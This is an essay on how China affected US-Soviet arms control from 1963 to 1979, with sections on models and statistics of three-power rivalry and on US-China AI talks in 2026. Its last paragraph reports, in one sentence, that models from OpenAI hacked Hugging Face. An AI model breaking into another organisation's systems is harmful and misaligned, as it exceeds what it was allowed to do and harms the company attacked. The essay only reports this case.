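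Dobrynin preferred to discuss West Germany. Washington was planning a NATO missile force, the Multilateral Force, that would give the West Germans some part in decisions about nuclear weapons. Dobrynin said this did not make it easier for his government to deal with China's nuclear ambitions. Kennedy was willing to consider giving up the force in exchange for Soviet help, but Rusk objected that the allies were too deeply involved. So the Soviets put their German problem ahead of their Chinese one, as they did again when they made the Moscow summit depend on Berlin.

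Soon after Harriman arrived in Moscow, Kennedy instructed him to tell Khrushchev that even a small Chinese nuclear force could be very dangerous to everyone. Harriman was also to find out Khrushchev's views on limiting or preventing such a force, and "his willingness either to take Soviet action or to accept U.S. action".

### How Khrushchev answered

When Harriman asked about China on 15 July, Khrushchev looked around the table, asked where China was, and suggested that Harriman go to Peking if he could get a visa. Harriman recorded the exchange in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*. Near the end of the meeting, Harriman asked what would happen when the Chinese exploded a bomb. Khrushchev said it was not useful to discuss what might happen somewhere. He added that exploding one bomb was different from building an arsenal, which so far only the United States and the Soviet Union could afford.

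Khrushchev returned to the subject on 26 July, the day after the initialling. According to Burr and Richelson, he said that nuclear weapons would make China "more restrained", because whoever lacked them shouted the loudest. In private talks that month he even claimed once that a Chinese arsenal would help the Soviet Union by strengthening the Communist bloc, though Hughes thought this was probably bombast.

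Harriman's record of 15 July does not show him asking Khrushchev the bluntest part of Kennedy's question, about Soviet or American action. That day, at least, Khrushchev was refusing to discuss the subject, not rejecting a plan to bomb China. Burr and Richelson think he could hardly have done otherwise, because the quarrel with Beijing already dismayed some of his colleagues and he would have been talking to a capitalist envoy about measures against a fellow socialist country.

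Hughes gave two further reasons in September. The Soviets believed that China was many years from having a useful arsenal, and they probably hoped that a friendlier leadership would replace Mao before then. He also suspected that they might "even dread" a Chinese bomb and were hiding their fear. The United States tried again in September 1964, when Bundy met Dobrynin once more, but the Soviets still showed no interest. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

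By August 1969 the positions were reversed, and Davydov was sounding out the Americans about an attack on China's nuclear programme. By then, Nixon was hoping to use China against the Soviets. The two governments' shared interest in holding back China was of little use because they did not feel it strongly at the same time.

### Restraining China and isolating it

Khrushchev refused to help stop the Chinese programme, but he seems to have had another use for the treaty. On 18 July Harriman suggested in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* that Khrushchev's first concern was his battle with the Chinese for leadership of the Communist movement. Since Khrushchev could not get China to sign, Harriman thought, he would persuade as many other governments as possible to do so, leaving the Chinese nearly alone in refusing something that people in poorer countries cared about deeply.

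Yuri Zhukov, the foreign editor of *Pravda*, had practically said so when he told Harriman that "all 130 countries" should join, and that underdeveloped countries, above all in Africa, would then put extremely great pressure on China. Harriman first called his theory too "nebulous" to affect American tactics. In a later *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, he thought it was becoming "crystal clear", because the Soviets wanted France to join and had avoided any wording in the withdrawal clause that would look like direct Soviet pressure on China.

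Kennedy had ordered Harriman to look for signs of Soviet concern about China, so Harriman may have been too ready to find them. France, for example, mattered to Moscow as a nuclear-armed member of NATO, regardless of China. But Gromyko made a similar point to Kennedy on 10 October, acknowledging that an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons would make China's political situation "more difficult and delicate".

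The treaty hardly slowed China's weapons programme, but isolating China did not require slowing it. Harriman told Khrushchev that no country could acquire a nuclear capability without testing in the atmosphere, so the ban would have been a serious obstacle for China if it had joined. Hughes concluded that without China's signature the treaty only made China look worse for going ahead. American politics also made it awkward to include China. On the day of the initialling, according to his *Telegram 333 from Moscow, July 25*, Harriman warned Gromyko about the China lobby in the Senate and looked for wording that would give the governments holding the treaty a right to object.

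Wang (2020) argues that Kennedy was trying to use the Sino-Soviet dispute to stifle China's nuclear programme, more than to make the dispute worse. Kennedy's remarks in January support this reading. But the plan depended on Moscow having leverage over Beijing, and the Soviets had given up most of theirs when they ended their aid. They could still threaten to attack China or cut off its remaining oil supplies, but little else.

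None of this resembles the Soviet fear, which Bahr and others noticed after July 1971, that Washington and Beijing would combine against Moscow. In 1963 Washington and Beijing were bitter enemies. Khrushchev apparently saw no danger in better relations between them, because in private talks he urged the United States to leave Taiwan, recognise the government in Beijing and admit it to the United Nations before it had nuclear weapons.

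### China's reply to the treaty

China faced isolation in 1963, but it did not become more cooperative. Beijing denounced the treaty and proposed four measures of its own, which Taiwan Today lists. Governments would dismantle their foreign bases and bring home any nuclear weapons stationed abroad, create nuclear-free zones that included all of the United States and the Soviet Union, stop all trade in nuclear weapons and the data for making them, and end all nuclear tests, including underground ones. Neither superpower would have accepted these terms, but they let China oppose the treaty without seeming to favour nuclear weapons.

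On 15 August the Chinese government went further and revealed Soviet secrets. It said that Moscow had promised China nuclear help in October 1957 but broken the promise in 1959 as a concession to the Americans, before Khrushchev's visit to Eisenhower. It accused the Soviets of ganging up with "imperialist bandits" and said that China had long since stopped relying on them for its nuclear strength.

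The Soviet government answered that its missiles already protected every socialist country, including China. On 21 August it argued that a few Chinese bombs would only cause the imperialists to aim more of theirs at China. It also said that more nuclear states would add nothing to the defence of the socialist camp, provided the camp was treated as a single whole. Hughes read that condition as a veiled threat to withdraw Soviet protection.

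The fear of being left out can make a government compromise only if it has something to gain, and China had little reason to give way. It had no Soviet aid left to lose, and the Americans were offering neither recognition nor security for signing. If China had signed, it would have given up an independent deterrent and still have depended on a Soviet guarantee that Moscow was beginning to qualify.

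### SALT II before the China announcement

The superpowers soon began negotiating a replacement for the five-year Interim Agreement. In November 1974 Gerald Ford, who had succeeded Nixon, agreed with Brezhnev at Vladivostok on equal limits for both countries. The talks then stalled over whether to count American cruise missiles and a Soviet bomber that NATO called the Backfire. In March 1977 President Jimmy Carter sent his Secretary of State, Cyrus Vance, to Moscow with a proposal for much deeper cuts, which the Soviets rejected as one-sided.

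Talks resumed that May, and the negotiators gradually settled the main limits, as Noring and colleagues recount in their State Department study of the summits. Each country would have no more than 2,250 missile launchers and bombers from 1981, and at most 1,320 of these could carry multiple warheads. By early autumn 1978 Carter hoped to meet Brezhnev late that year or early in 1979. Brezhnev had said several times that he favoured a "well prepared" summit to sign the treaty.

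One remaining dispute concerned telemetry, the technical data a missile radios back during a test flight. American intelligence used these signals to learn what a missile could do, and could learn much less if the Soviets encrypted them. The delegations in Geneva had agreed to forbid encryption that interfered with checking compliance. Vance supported this limited ban, but the CIA's director, Stansfield Turner, and other officials wanted to forbid all telemetry encryption. The two sides also still disagreed about the Backfire. The Soviets maintained that it was a medium-range aircraft outside the treaty's scope, though they seemed willing to promise separately not to increase production significantly.

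### December 1978 to June 1979

On 15 December 1978 the United States and China announced that they would establish full diplomatic relations on 1 January. Vance and Gromyko met in Geneva the following week to try to finish SALT II. They worked out new language on telemetry, but during the meetings Washington instructed Vance to reserve the right to challenge Soviet encryption under the treaty. They parted without an agreement.

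Brezhnev's first response to the announcement was mild. He wrote to Carter that he hoped the new relationship would not prevent an early SALT agreement. The Soviet press was soon much angrier. Deng, by now China's dominant leader, toured the United States from late January to early February, and the Soviets began to worry that the Americans would sell China weapons. Carter said the United States would not, but the Soviets did not believe him.

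In November 1978 Vietnam signed a treaty of friendship with the Soviet Union, and in December it invaded Cambodia, whose government China supported. Deng told Carter in Washington that he intended to punish Vietnam. Carter advised against it, but on 17 February 1979, twelve days after Deng left the United States, Chinese troops crossed the Vietnamese border. They withdrew about a month later. The Soviet leaders could easily suspect that Deng had obtained American consent.

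As in May 1972, Moscow had to decide whether to keep negotiating while a hostile power attacked its Vietnamese ally. It neither attacked China nor broke off SALT. Vance and Dobrynin met about 25 times between January and June. On 11 May the two governments announced a summit in Vienna, chosen because Brezhnev was apparently too ill to travel to the United States. Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II there on 18 June.

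### What delayed the summit

According to Noring and colleagues, some State Department officials believed that the decision on China seriously complicated relations with Moscow and delayed the summit. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, thought that too many SALT issues remained open, including telemetry and the Backfire bomber. Both sides had a stake in their explanations. Brzezinski favoured exploiting the relationship with China and would not have wanted to be blamed for delaying an arms treaty. The State Department under Vance had put SALT first and had reason to blame the China policy that got in the way.

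The 25 meetings support Brzezinski, since diplomats would not have needed five months of weekly sessions if the treaty had been ready. The instructions Vance received in Geneva also support him. Washington was reopening the telemetry question that week, so the Soviets were not solely to blame for the failure to finish.

The Backfire is a much weaker example. Carter and Brezhnev met in Vienna in June with the bomber issue still unsettled and had to discuss it at length there, so they could perhaps have met in January too.

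The delay also led to new technical problems. Early in 1979, after the revolution in Iran, the United States lost the stations there that it used to monitor Soviet missile tests, which made the Americans more worried about encryption. If Moscow did hold back for a few weeks because of China, that may have indirectly caused part of the later argument over verification, and the delay cannot be divided neatly between the two causes.

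Six months passed between the China announcement and the Vienna summit. Normalisation probably accounts for some of that gap, and telemetry for more. For a comparison with 1971, though, how much each contributed matters less than the lack of any sign that the announcement brought the summit forward. Even Brzezinski expected only that using the relationship with China would produce a Soviet response "one way or the other".

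### What was different in 1971

In July 1971 Washington and Beijing had agreed on little more than a visit, and Moscow could hope to limit their new friendship by improving its own relations with Nixon. By December 1978 the United States had decided to recognise China, and no Soviet concession on missiles could undo that. Moscow could still hope to prevent arms sales to China, but Carter had ruled these out without asking for anything in return. The Soviets therefore had little to gain by making concessions on SALT, whether or not they believed him.

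Nixon had offered something to each rival, and so did Carter, who offered Brezhnev a treaty and a summit. But American policy was leaning towards China, which was getting many of the other benefits. In July 1979, three weeks after the Vienna summit, the United States signed an agreement to give Chinese goods the favourable tariffs it still denied to Soviet ones.

| | 1963 | 1971–72 | 1978–79 |
|---|---|---|---|
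| US relations with China | Hostile, with no diplomatic relations | First high-level visits | Full diplomatic relations |
| Could Moscow hope to prevent an alignment? | It had none to prevent | Yes | Only a closer military one |
| US offer to Moscow | Test ban | SALT I, a summit and the prospect of trade | SALT II and a summit |
| US offer to Beijing | None | A presidential visit and better relations | Recognition, then a trade agreement |
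| Probable effect of China on Moscow | Made it easier to sign | Hastened the commitment to a summit | Some delay |

The comparison supports a modest version of the case for triangular diplomacy. An American approach to China gave Moscow a reason to hurry when Moscow could still influence the outcome and Washington had something to offer the Soviets. It is hard to tell from three cases which condition mattered more, because both were present in 1971 and weaker in 1978. The Berlin talks were also close to success in the summer of 1971, whereas Carter had no comparable settlement to offer in the winter of 1978.

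The years without agreements are a bigger problem for the claim that the rivalry itself produced restraint. The Soviet Union and China were enemies throughout 1975 and 1976, when the SALT II talks were stalled over bombers and cruise missiles. They were still enemies in January 1980, when Carter asked the Senate to delay considering SALT II because Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan. The Senate never approved the treaty.

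## Models and measurements of three-power rivalry

Three cases are too few to establish when, in general, a quarrel with one rival makes a country more willing to sign an agreement with another. Political scientists have studied the question using simple models of how three powers should behave and statistics on how the United States, the Soviet Union and China behaved over about forty years. The models clarify the case for triangular diplomacy, but the statistics support it less than a reader of Kissinger's memoirs would expect.

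### Dittmer's three triangles

In *The Strategic Triangle*, the political scientist Lowell Dittmer (1981) set two conditions for treating three states as a triangle. Each state must recognise that all three matter strategically, and the relationship between any two must depend partly on each one's relationship with the third.

Dittmer then distinguished three patterns. In a ménage à trois, all three pairs are on good terms. In a stable marriage, two states are on good terms and exclude the third. In a romantic triangle, one state, the pivot, is on good terms with two suitors and plays them off against each other.

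The table lists the positions a state can hold, from best to worst. The ranking needs only two assumptions: the state wants as many friendly relationships as possible and, other things being equal, prefers the other two states to be at odds.

| Position | Friendly ties | Relations between the other two | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivot of a romantic triangle | 2 | Hostile | United States, 1972 |
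| Member of a ménage à trois | 2 | Friendly | None in the Cold War before 1972 |
| Partner in a stable marriage | 1 | Hostile | China and the Soviet Union, early 1950s |
| Suitor in a romantic triangle | 1 | Friendly | China and the Soviet Union, 1972 |
| One of three mutual enemies | 0 | Hostile | All three, roughly, in summer 1969 |
| Outsider to a stable marriage | 0 | Friendly | United States, early 1950s |

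We can infer from this ranking what each state will try to change. A suitor gains by making peace with the other suitor, or by ending the other's friendship with the pivot while keeping its own. Moscow seems to have tried both. It proposed the pact on provocative attack to Washington in 1970, and Brezhnev reportedly offered Beijing a nonaggression pact early in 1971. The pivot gains from neither change, so it wants its suitors to stay at odds. But it has reason to fear a war between them, because it might then have to choose a side.

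According to Dittmer, states try to preserve a pattern of relations they like by committing themselves to a treaty or a common ideology, and crises then test the commitment. The Sino-Soviet alliance had both, but it still broke down within about a decade. The common ideology may even have worsened relations, because each party could accuse the other of betraying it.

A romantic triangle is especially hard to fix in place. A broad treaty with one rival looks to the other like an alliance against it, which is why the proposed pact on provocative attack would have been so damaging in Beijing. SALT I was easier to combine with the opening to China because it limited only the superpowers' own weapons. Even so, Washington promised Beijing in May 1971 that it would make no agreement directed against China.

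### Placing 1969, 1971 and 1972

In the summer of 1969 the three powers did not quite fit any of Dittmer's patterns. Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting, the United States and China had no diplomatic relations, and the superpowers were rivals who had agreed to talk about missiles but had not started. One could call this a weak marriage between the superpowers, as Beijing did when it accused them of collusion, or a quarrel among three enemies, depending on where one draws the line between friendly and hostile.

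The preconditions were at least beginning to hold for China. Dittmer cites a 1977 article by Linda Dillon, Bruce Burton and Walter Soderland, who found that official Chinese perceptions of the superpowers shifted significantly between late 1968 and early 1969. They concluded that fear of a Soviet attack was the most important influence on China's new foreign policy. Dittmer adds that John Garver qualified these conclusions.

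The model works better for July 1971. When Nixon announced his trip to Beijing, the Soviet Union risked becoming the outsider to a marriage, the worst position in the table. Inviting Nixon to Moscow could at least secure it a place as a suitor, and it issued the invitation within four weeks. But during the first half of the year, the United States had been making itself the pivot in secret. Soviet leaders could not respond to the triangle because they did not know they were in one, so the model does little to explain the SALT understanding of May.

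The three powers came closest to the romantic triangle in 1972, when Nixon visited Beijing and Moscow within three months. Even then, "friendly" overstates relations between Washington and Moscow, since Nixon mined the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, two weeks before he arrived in Moscow. The triangle also leaves out North Vietnam and West Germany, whose affairs the Politburo was arguing about when it decided whether to receive him.

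Dittmer deliberately treats each state as a single rational actor, "ignoring all but international payoffs", and considers governments' actual motives irrelevant to the logic of the patterns. That is reasonable in a theory of incentives, but we cannot use the model to judge whether the Soviet party congress or Nixon's re-election campaign mattered more than China, because it excludes domestic politics.

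Policy planners were also divided over how useful the idea was, more than a decade after Nixon had supposedly shown how to apply it. In May 1983 the RAND Corporation held a two-day workshop on American policy towards Moscow and Beijing. Levin and Pollack (1984), in *Managing the Strategic Triangle*, report that participants disagreed considerably about the value of the concept and were very unsure whether, or how, to relate China policy to dealings with the Soviet Union.

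The triangle has been more useful for explaining bargaining between Washington and Beijing. Ross argues in *International Bargaining and Domestic Politics* that shifts in the triangle changed the two governments' relative bargaining strength after 1972, and with it Beijing's readiness to press for changes in American relations with Taiwan. So Washington's advantage as the pivot varied, and Beijing could ask for more when Washington needed it more.

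### How to divide opponents

Dittmer's model describes positions but explains less about how a state can move its opponents from one to another. In *Preventing Enemy Coalitions*, Timothy Crawford (2011) studies what he calls wedge strategies, which states use to prevent or break up hostile alliances. He thinks these strategies are most likely to have a large effect when they use selective accommodation, in which the divider offers a potential adversary concessions or other inducements to detach and neutralise it.

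Both defensive and expansionist states accommodate possible opponents to keep them from combining. A defender accommodates a lesser threat so that it will not join the main one. Britain tried this with Italy in the late 1930s, but Italy joined Germany anyway. An expansionist accommodates states that might combine to stop it, hoping they will leave the resistance to others, join the stronger side or keep out of the way. Germany did this successfully in August 1939, when it signed a pact with the Soviet Union a week before invading Poland.

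*The Power to Divide* (Crawford 2022) argues that states trying to divide their enemies do best when they credibly accommodate an enemy's established or likely allies. This helps to explain why Moscow failed to win China back. If Brezhnev did offer a nonaggression pact in 1971, he did so while keeping large forces near the Chinese border and refusing to pull back from disputed territory, so Beijing had little reason to believe him. Nixon's approach was more credible because he had already eased trade controls and ended the naval patrol of the Taiwan Strait, and because China could see that the United States needed help against the Soviet Union.

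A state trying to divide its rivals must also consider its own allies. According to CNA's *Countering Chinese and Russian Alliance Wedge Strategies* (2022), a summary of a talk by Crawford, the questions for such a state include whether its allies share its main enemy and agree on whether to accommodate or coerce. Taiwan's main enemy was the government Nixon was courting, so the opening to China came partly at Taiwan's expense. West Germany shared Washington's main enemy, the Soviet Union, but Brandt was accommodating Moscow. This helped Nixon, because Moscow did not want to endanger Brandt's treaties by cancelling the summit.

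Nixon's policy differed somewhat from a wedge strategy in Crawford's sense. The Soviet Union and China had split years before he took office, and he accommodated both. He wanted an agreement with his main opponent, whereas Crawford's defender mainly wants to leave that opponent with fewer allies. These aims can conflict, because a government that feels isolated may prefer to arm.

Yasuhiro Izumikawa disputes the claim that rewards divide enemies better than coercion, which is supposed to push them closer together. He finds enough historical cases to contradict it and argues that states usually prefer rewards but turn to coercion when they perceive a grave threat. The border crisis of 1969 gives some support to both views. Soviet threats brought China to the negotiating table but also helped drive it towards the United States, which was much worse for Moscow than the border patrols had been.

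### When a third power tips the decision

A simple illustration shows how a third power could change a government's mind about an arms limit. It does not come from Dittmer or Crawford, and the numbers are invented. A government accepts the limit when

g − c + pL > 0

Here g is the direct gain from the limit, such as the money saved or the weapons the rival gives up, and c is the loss from accepting it. L is the loss the government would suffer if its rival aligned with the third party, and p is how much the limit reduces the risk of that alignment.

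If g = 2 and c = 3, the government refuses a limit considered only on its merits. Suppose, however, that the limit would reduce the chance of its rival aligning with the third party from 50 to 20 per cent, so that p = 0.3. If L = 5, this reduction is worth 1.5, and the government accepts the limit for a net gain of 0.5.

The third party can also raise the cost, c. A government fighting a border war may fear that its rival will exploit its weakness in negotiations, as Cohen thought the Soviet leaders feared in 1969. A limit may also leave the government exposed to a third party that has not accepted one, as an ABM ceiling left Soviet cities exposed to Chinese missiles. If either problem raises c by 1, the total falls to −0.5 and the government refuses again.

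| Situation | g | c | p | L | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The limit does not affect alignment | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 | −1 | Refuse |
| The limit makes alignment much less likely | 2 | 3 | 0.3 | 5 | 0.5 | Accept |
| The same, with a border war or an unrestrained third party | 2 | 4 | 0.3 | 5 | −0.5 | Refuse |
| A border war that also makes the limit more useful against alignment | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | Accept |
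| Alignment is very unlikely, or almost settled | 2 | 3 | 0.05 | 5 | −0.75 | Refuse |

The fourth row matters for 1969, when the border war probably made negotiating harder for Moscow but also gave it more reason to keep Washington away from Beijing. In principle, either effect could have been larger. The last row covers two opposite situations, because a limit can do little about an alignment that nobody expects, as in 1963, or one that has largely happened, as by the end of 1978.

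p is distinct from the danger of alignment itself. A government may greatly fear an alignment and still make no concession if it thinks conceding would not prevent the alignment. Reassurance can also weaken the incentive to concede. When Kissinger told Dobrynin in July 1971 that the United States could do nothing to help China against the Soviet Union, he was implying that L was small. If the Soviet leaders had believed him, they would have had less reason to hurry.

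A third party can also make an arms treaty less risky for one side to sign by helping it verify the other side's compliance. Dittmer mentions that after the United States lost its monitoring stations in Iran, Deng Xiaoping suggested that the Americans could set up facilities in China to observe Soviet missile tests.

Game theorists call it deadlock when each side would rather have both build weapons than have both hold back. Crescenzi, Best and Kwon (2010), in *Reciprocity in International Studies*, a review of the field, describe work by George Downs and colleagues on arms races of this kind. Promising to return restraint for restraint does not help, because neither side wants the exchange, but linking arms to another issue may. In the illustration, the fear of alignment serves as such a link by giving a government that dislikes the limit a separate reason to sign.

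The illustration is less useful for explaining the date of the Moscow summit. Moscow had accepted the outline of SALT in April 1971 and had said it was willing to meet Nixon, so by August it was mainly deciding how long to hold out. Suppose a government can extract concessions worth w by waiting a few more months, but doing so adds a risk q that its rival aligns with the third party. It should stop waiting when the expected loss from that alignment, qL, is greater than w. With w = 1 and L = 5, it should stop once q exceeds 0.2. On this account, Nixon's announcement made delay more dangerous for Soviet leaders who were already willing to meet, which fits the evidence better than the idea that it made them want a summit they had previously rejected.

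Neither formula can prove that China mattered, because an analyst can choose values that produce any answer. Both formulas also treat a government as one person. Podgorny and Kosygin are unlikely to have agreed on g or c in May 1972, and the outcome depended partly on whose estimate prevailed.

### Counting forty years of events

In *Three-Way Street* (1990), Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman examined relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China from 1948 to 1989 for evidence that the three powers regularly behaved as a triangle.

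Researchers used three sets of events data. Coders create these data by reading newspapers and other published reports, recording what one government did or said to another, and classifying each event by how cooperative or hostile it was. Researchers then combine the events into a series showing how, for example, Soviet conduct towards China changed over time. Three countries produce six series because each acts towards the other two.

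Goldstein and Freeman analysed the series with vector autoregression, a statistical method that predicts each series from the past values of all of them. For Soviet conduct towards the United States, the equation has roughly this form:

Soviet conduct towards the US now = a constant + past Soviet conduct towards the US + past US conduct towards the Soviet Union + past conduct between China and each superpower + an error

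Each group of terms tests a different explanation of present Soviet conduct. If past Soviet conduct predicts it, that is bureaucratic inertia. If past American conduct predicts it, the Soviets are reciprocating. If past dealings with China improve the prediction after controlling for both, there is a triangular response.

According to Crescenzi and colleagues, Goldstein and Freeman found inertia and bilateral reciprocity in all three countries, which tended to answer cooperation with cooperation. None regularly became more cooperative after hostile treatment. This is a reason to be cautious about generalising from 1969, when Soviet threats led China to negotiate.

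Crescenzi and colleagues found triangular reciprocity only between the Soviet Union and China. As each cooperated more with the United States, hostility between the two increased significantly. The researchers interpret this as the two Communist powers punishing each other for getting closer to Washington, and infer that the United States had more weight in the triangle than either of the others.

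Goldstein and Freeman's findings fit poorly with the usual case for triangular diplomacy. Nixon and Kissinger hoped that better American relations with China would make the Soviets more cooperative towards the United States, but Goldstein and Freeman did not find that as a regular pattern. Their findings fit better with Nikolova's argument that the opening to China did harm in Asia, where Moscow strengthened its position around China while it negotiated with Nixon.

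It does not rule out a Chinese effect in 1971. The decisions about the Moscow summit occupied only a few of the 480 months in the forty years, so a one-time response could easily disappear in an average. But the claim that the opening to China hurried the Soviets must rest on documents from that year rather than on a general law of three-power rivalry.

Goldstein and Freeman's later article, *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations* (1991), described the conduct of all three powers as a relatively stable mix of bureaucratic routine and reciprocity. It also reported complex and asymmetrical connections among the three pairs of powers, "consistent with the notion of a strategic triangle". That wording allows for a triangle in which only some sides respond to the others.

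They were less careful about the future. In the book they expected relations to improve in a pattern of "two steps forward, one step back", and argued against any return to major hostility. Washington's relations with both Moscow and Beijing have since become much worse than they were in 1990.

### Later tests

Sheen Rajmaira and Michael Ward, also writing in 1990 and using similar data, questioned even bilateral reciprocity. They found no evidence of the short-term responses that Goldstein and Freeman reported. Instead, each of the three powers mostly continued its own past behaviour, and relations returned to a normal level after crises disturbed them. If they are right, a single dramatic visit should have had only a temporary effect on how the three powers treated one another.

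The normal level itself could change. Ward and Rajmaira (1992), in *Reciprocity and Norms in U.S.-Soviet Foreign Policy*, studied the superpowers from 1948 to 1988 and found a marked shift in both conflict and cooperation after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. A model that averages over four decades may miss differences between Soviet leaders.

Crescenzi and colleagues' review also covers William Dixon's 1986 test of whether the superpowers answered an action in kind or on a different issue. Both tended to answer political actions with political ones, but American responses to military and cultural actions were more often on a different issue. Linkage thus seems to have been a more general American habit than Kissinger's use of it might suggest.

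In 2003 James Lebovic asked how much hostility each superpower would tolerate before it stopped cooperating. He found that both were more likely to tolerate hostile acts when they had been cooperating beforehand. This could explain Soviet cooperation in May 1972 without reference to China. When Nixon mined Haiphong that month, the superpowers had been holding arms talks for two and a half years and had nearly finished an agreement, whereas in 1965 they had nothing comparable. The finding describes only a tendency, though, and prior cooperation could have mattered alongside Soviet worry about China.

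Goldstein later moved partly away from the triangular model. *Great-Power Cooperation under Conditions of Limited Reciprocity* (Goldstein 1995) uses the results of the 1990 study to build a formal model of relations between the United States and China. Crescenzi and colleagues note that his evidence supported a model with two players rather than more. He found that cooperation could emerge even if each government returned only part of what it received, provided that both cared enough about the future. So Washington and Moscow could have sustained an arms agreement through such limited reciprocity, without either fearing a third power.

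Triangular responses were also uncommon in the Middle East. Goldstein, Pevehouse and colleagues (2001), in *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97*, applied the same method to twelve pairs of governments and other parties. Most reciprocated each other's behaviour, but only a few responded significantly to US actions, mainly in cases involving Iraq and in Israeli-Palestinian relations. Neither reciprocity nor triangular responses predicted long-term changes in cooperation. One or both seemed necessary for cooperation to grow, but not sufficient.

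Historians working from diplomatic evidence have been more willing to see a triangular relationship, though not always a helpful one. Aaron Friedberg (1983), in *The Collapsing Triangle*, argues that anxiety about American policy in Asia encouraged Moscow to seek better relations with the West, but may also have contributed to the later decline of détente and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. If he is right, these opposing effects could nearly cancel out in a statistical average over the whole period.

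### What event counts miss

Events data are particularly weak on this subject because coders can record only what somebody published. Kissinger and Dobrynin worked out the basis of the SALT bargain in private between January and April 1971, and Moscow agreed in principle in February, before China had invited the American table tennis team. In a public record, the bargain appears on 20 May, about a month after the team went to China, so a statistician could reasonably mistake it for a Soviet response to the Chinese opening.

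The Moscow summit raises the opposite problem, because it was announced long after the Soviets issued the invitation. Nixon announced his trip to Beijing on 15 July 1971, and Dobrynin delivered the Soviet invitation 26 days later. The governments did not announce the Moscow summit until 12 October, 89 days after the China announcement. In monthly data on the announcements, a response that took less than four weeks would seem to have taken three months. Yearly data would not even show which announcement came first, since both fall in 1971.

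A monthly total can also hide the mix of conflict and cooperation behind it. In May 1972 Nixon mined the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, and then signed the first strategic arms agreements with Moscow. On a single scale, the conflict and cooperation partly cancel out, and the month may look fairly ordinary. Separate scales avoid this, but researchers still have to decide how many points to give a minefield or a treaty. Crescenzi and colleagues report that researchers have argued at length over such weights.

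Goldstein and Freeman also examined six cooperative initiatives individually, from Zhou Enlai's at the Bandung conference in 1955 to Gorbachev's speech in Vladivostok in 1986. One was Nixon's visit to China, which they place in February 1972. By then the Soviets had already invited Nixon to Moscow and accepted a date. A study that starts with the China visit can help explain how the Soviets behaved that spring, but the visit had been announced seven months earlier, and that announcement may have hurried the Soviet invitation.

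## What the United States and China have agreed about AI

During 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks about AI, to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and, by the American account, to keep humans involved in major military operations. None of these commitments limits how powerful an AI system either country may build. SALT I, by contrast, froze the number of missile launchers, which each superpower could count from satellites.

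American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

### Beijing in May

President Donald Trump visited Beijing in mid-May. On 14 May David Lawder of Reuters reported that the two delegations were discussing AI "guardrails" and would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state bad actors from exploiting the most powerful models. The subject was topical because Mythos, a new model from the American company Anthropic, had exposed serious security flaws in widely used software, and criminals with such a model could look for the same flaws.

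The Trump-Xi summit ended without a protocol. The leaders discussed working together on shared safety standards but signed nothing, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". CSIS, a Washington research institute, notes in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* that neither government's account of the meeting explicitly mentioned the contest over technology.

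It is unclear whether the leaders discussed chips. The Next Web reported that Trump, speaking aboard Air Force One, said the agenda had included both guardrails and the H200, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. The US trade representative said chip export controls never came up. Both statements could be true if the leaders discussed H200 sales that Washington had already licensed, but not the export controls themselves.

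American opinion on the planned talks was divided, but not neatly along party lines. Semafor found that even people who saw value in talking were wary of trusting China, while others thought talks could backfire.

### New York and Washington in September

On 20 September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, an Associated Press report. The Chinese state news agency said only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks did not cover chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

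*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the New York meeting four days later as the two countries' first dialogue on AI. It was at most the first of Trump's second term, since the two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva in 2024.

On the same day, 24 September, Trump and Xi met at the White House and described their aims differently. Trump had posted that morning that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too. Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Roytburg treats this as a contrast between a hands-off president and a leader presenting himself as the responsible one. But Trump was partly right about China's position, because neither government wanted to slow down. According to Stan, Beijing had recently dismissed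 the AI industry's own proposal for a slowdown as fearmongering.

The summit produced two texts. The Chinese version is in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The American version is a White House fact sheet, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes.

| | Chinese text | American text |
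|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" |
| Status | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it | The two countries "established" it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "in November 2026" | "by November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for "AI incidents" | The same for "SI incidents" |

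The most visible difference between the two texts is what they call the technology. The White House said that both countries had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but China's text uses "AI" throughout. The texts almost certainly refer to the same systems, because Trump wanted a new word for the whole technology and signed an order on 29 September replacing the term "artificial intelligence", according to a White House *Fact Sheet* (2026). The difference would have mattered if the White House had used the term as researchers usually do, for systems far more capable than any human, because incidents involving those would be much rarer.

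Neither text explains how the channel would work. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using it and what each government would have to tell the other. The US-Soviet agreement of September 1971 on accidental nuclear war was much more specific on both points.

According to Roytburg, in the summer of 2026 models belonging to the American company OpenAI hacked another company, Hugging Face, which then defended itself with an open model from China. Neither text specifies whether Washington should tell Beijing about such an event, or would have to do so only if the models had broken into a Chinese network.

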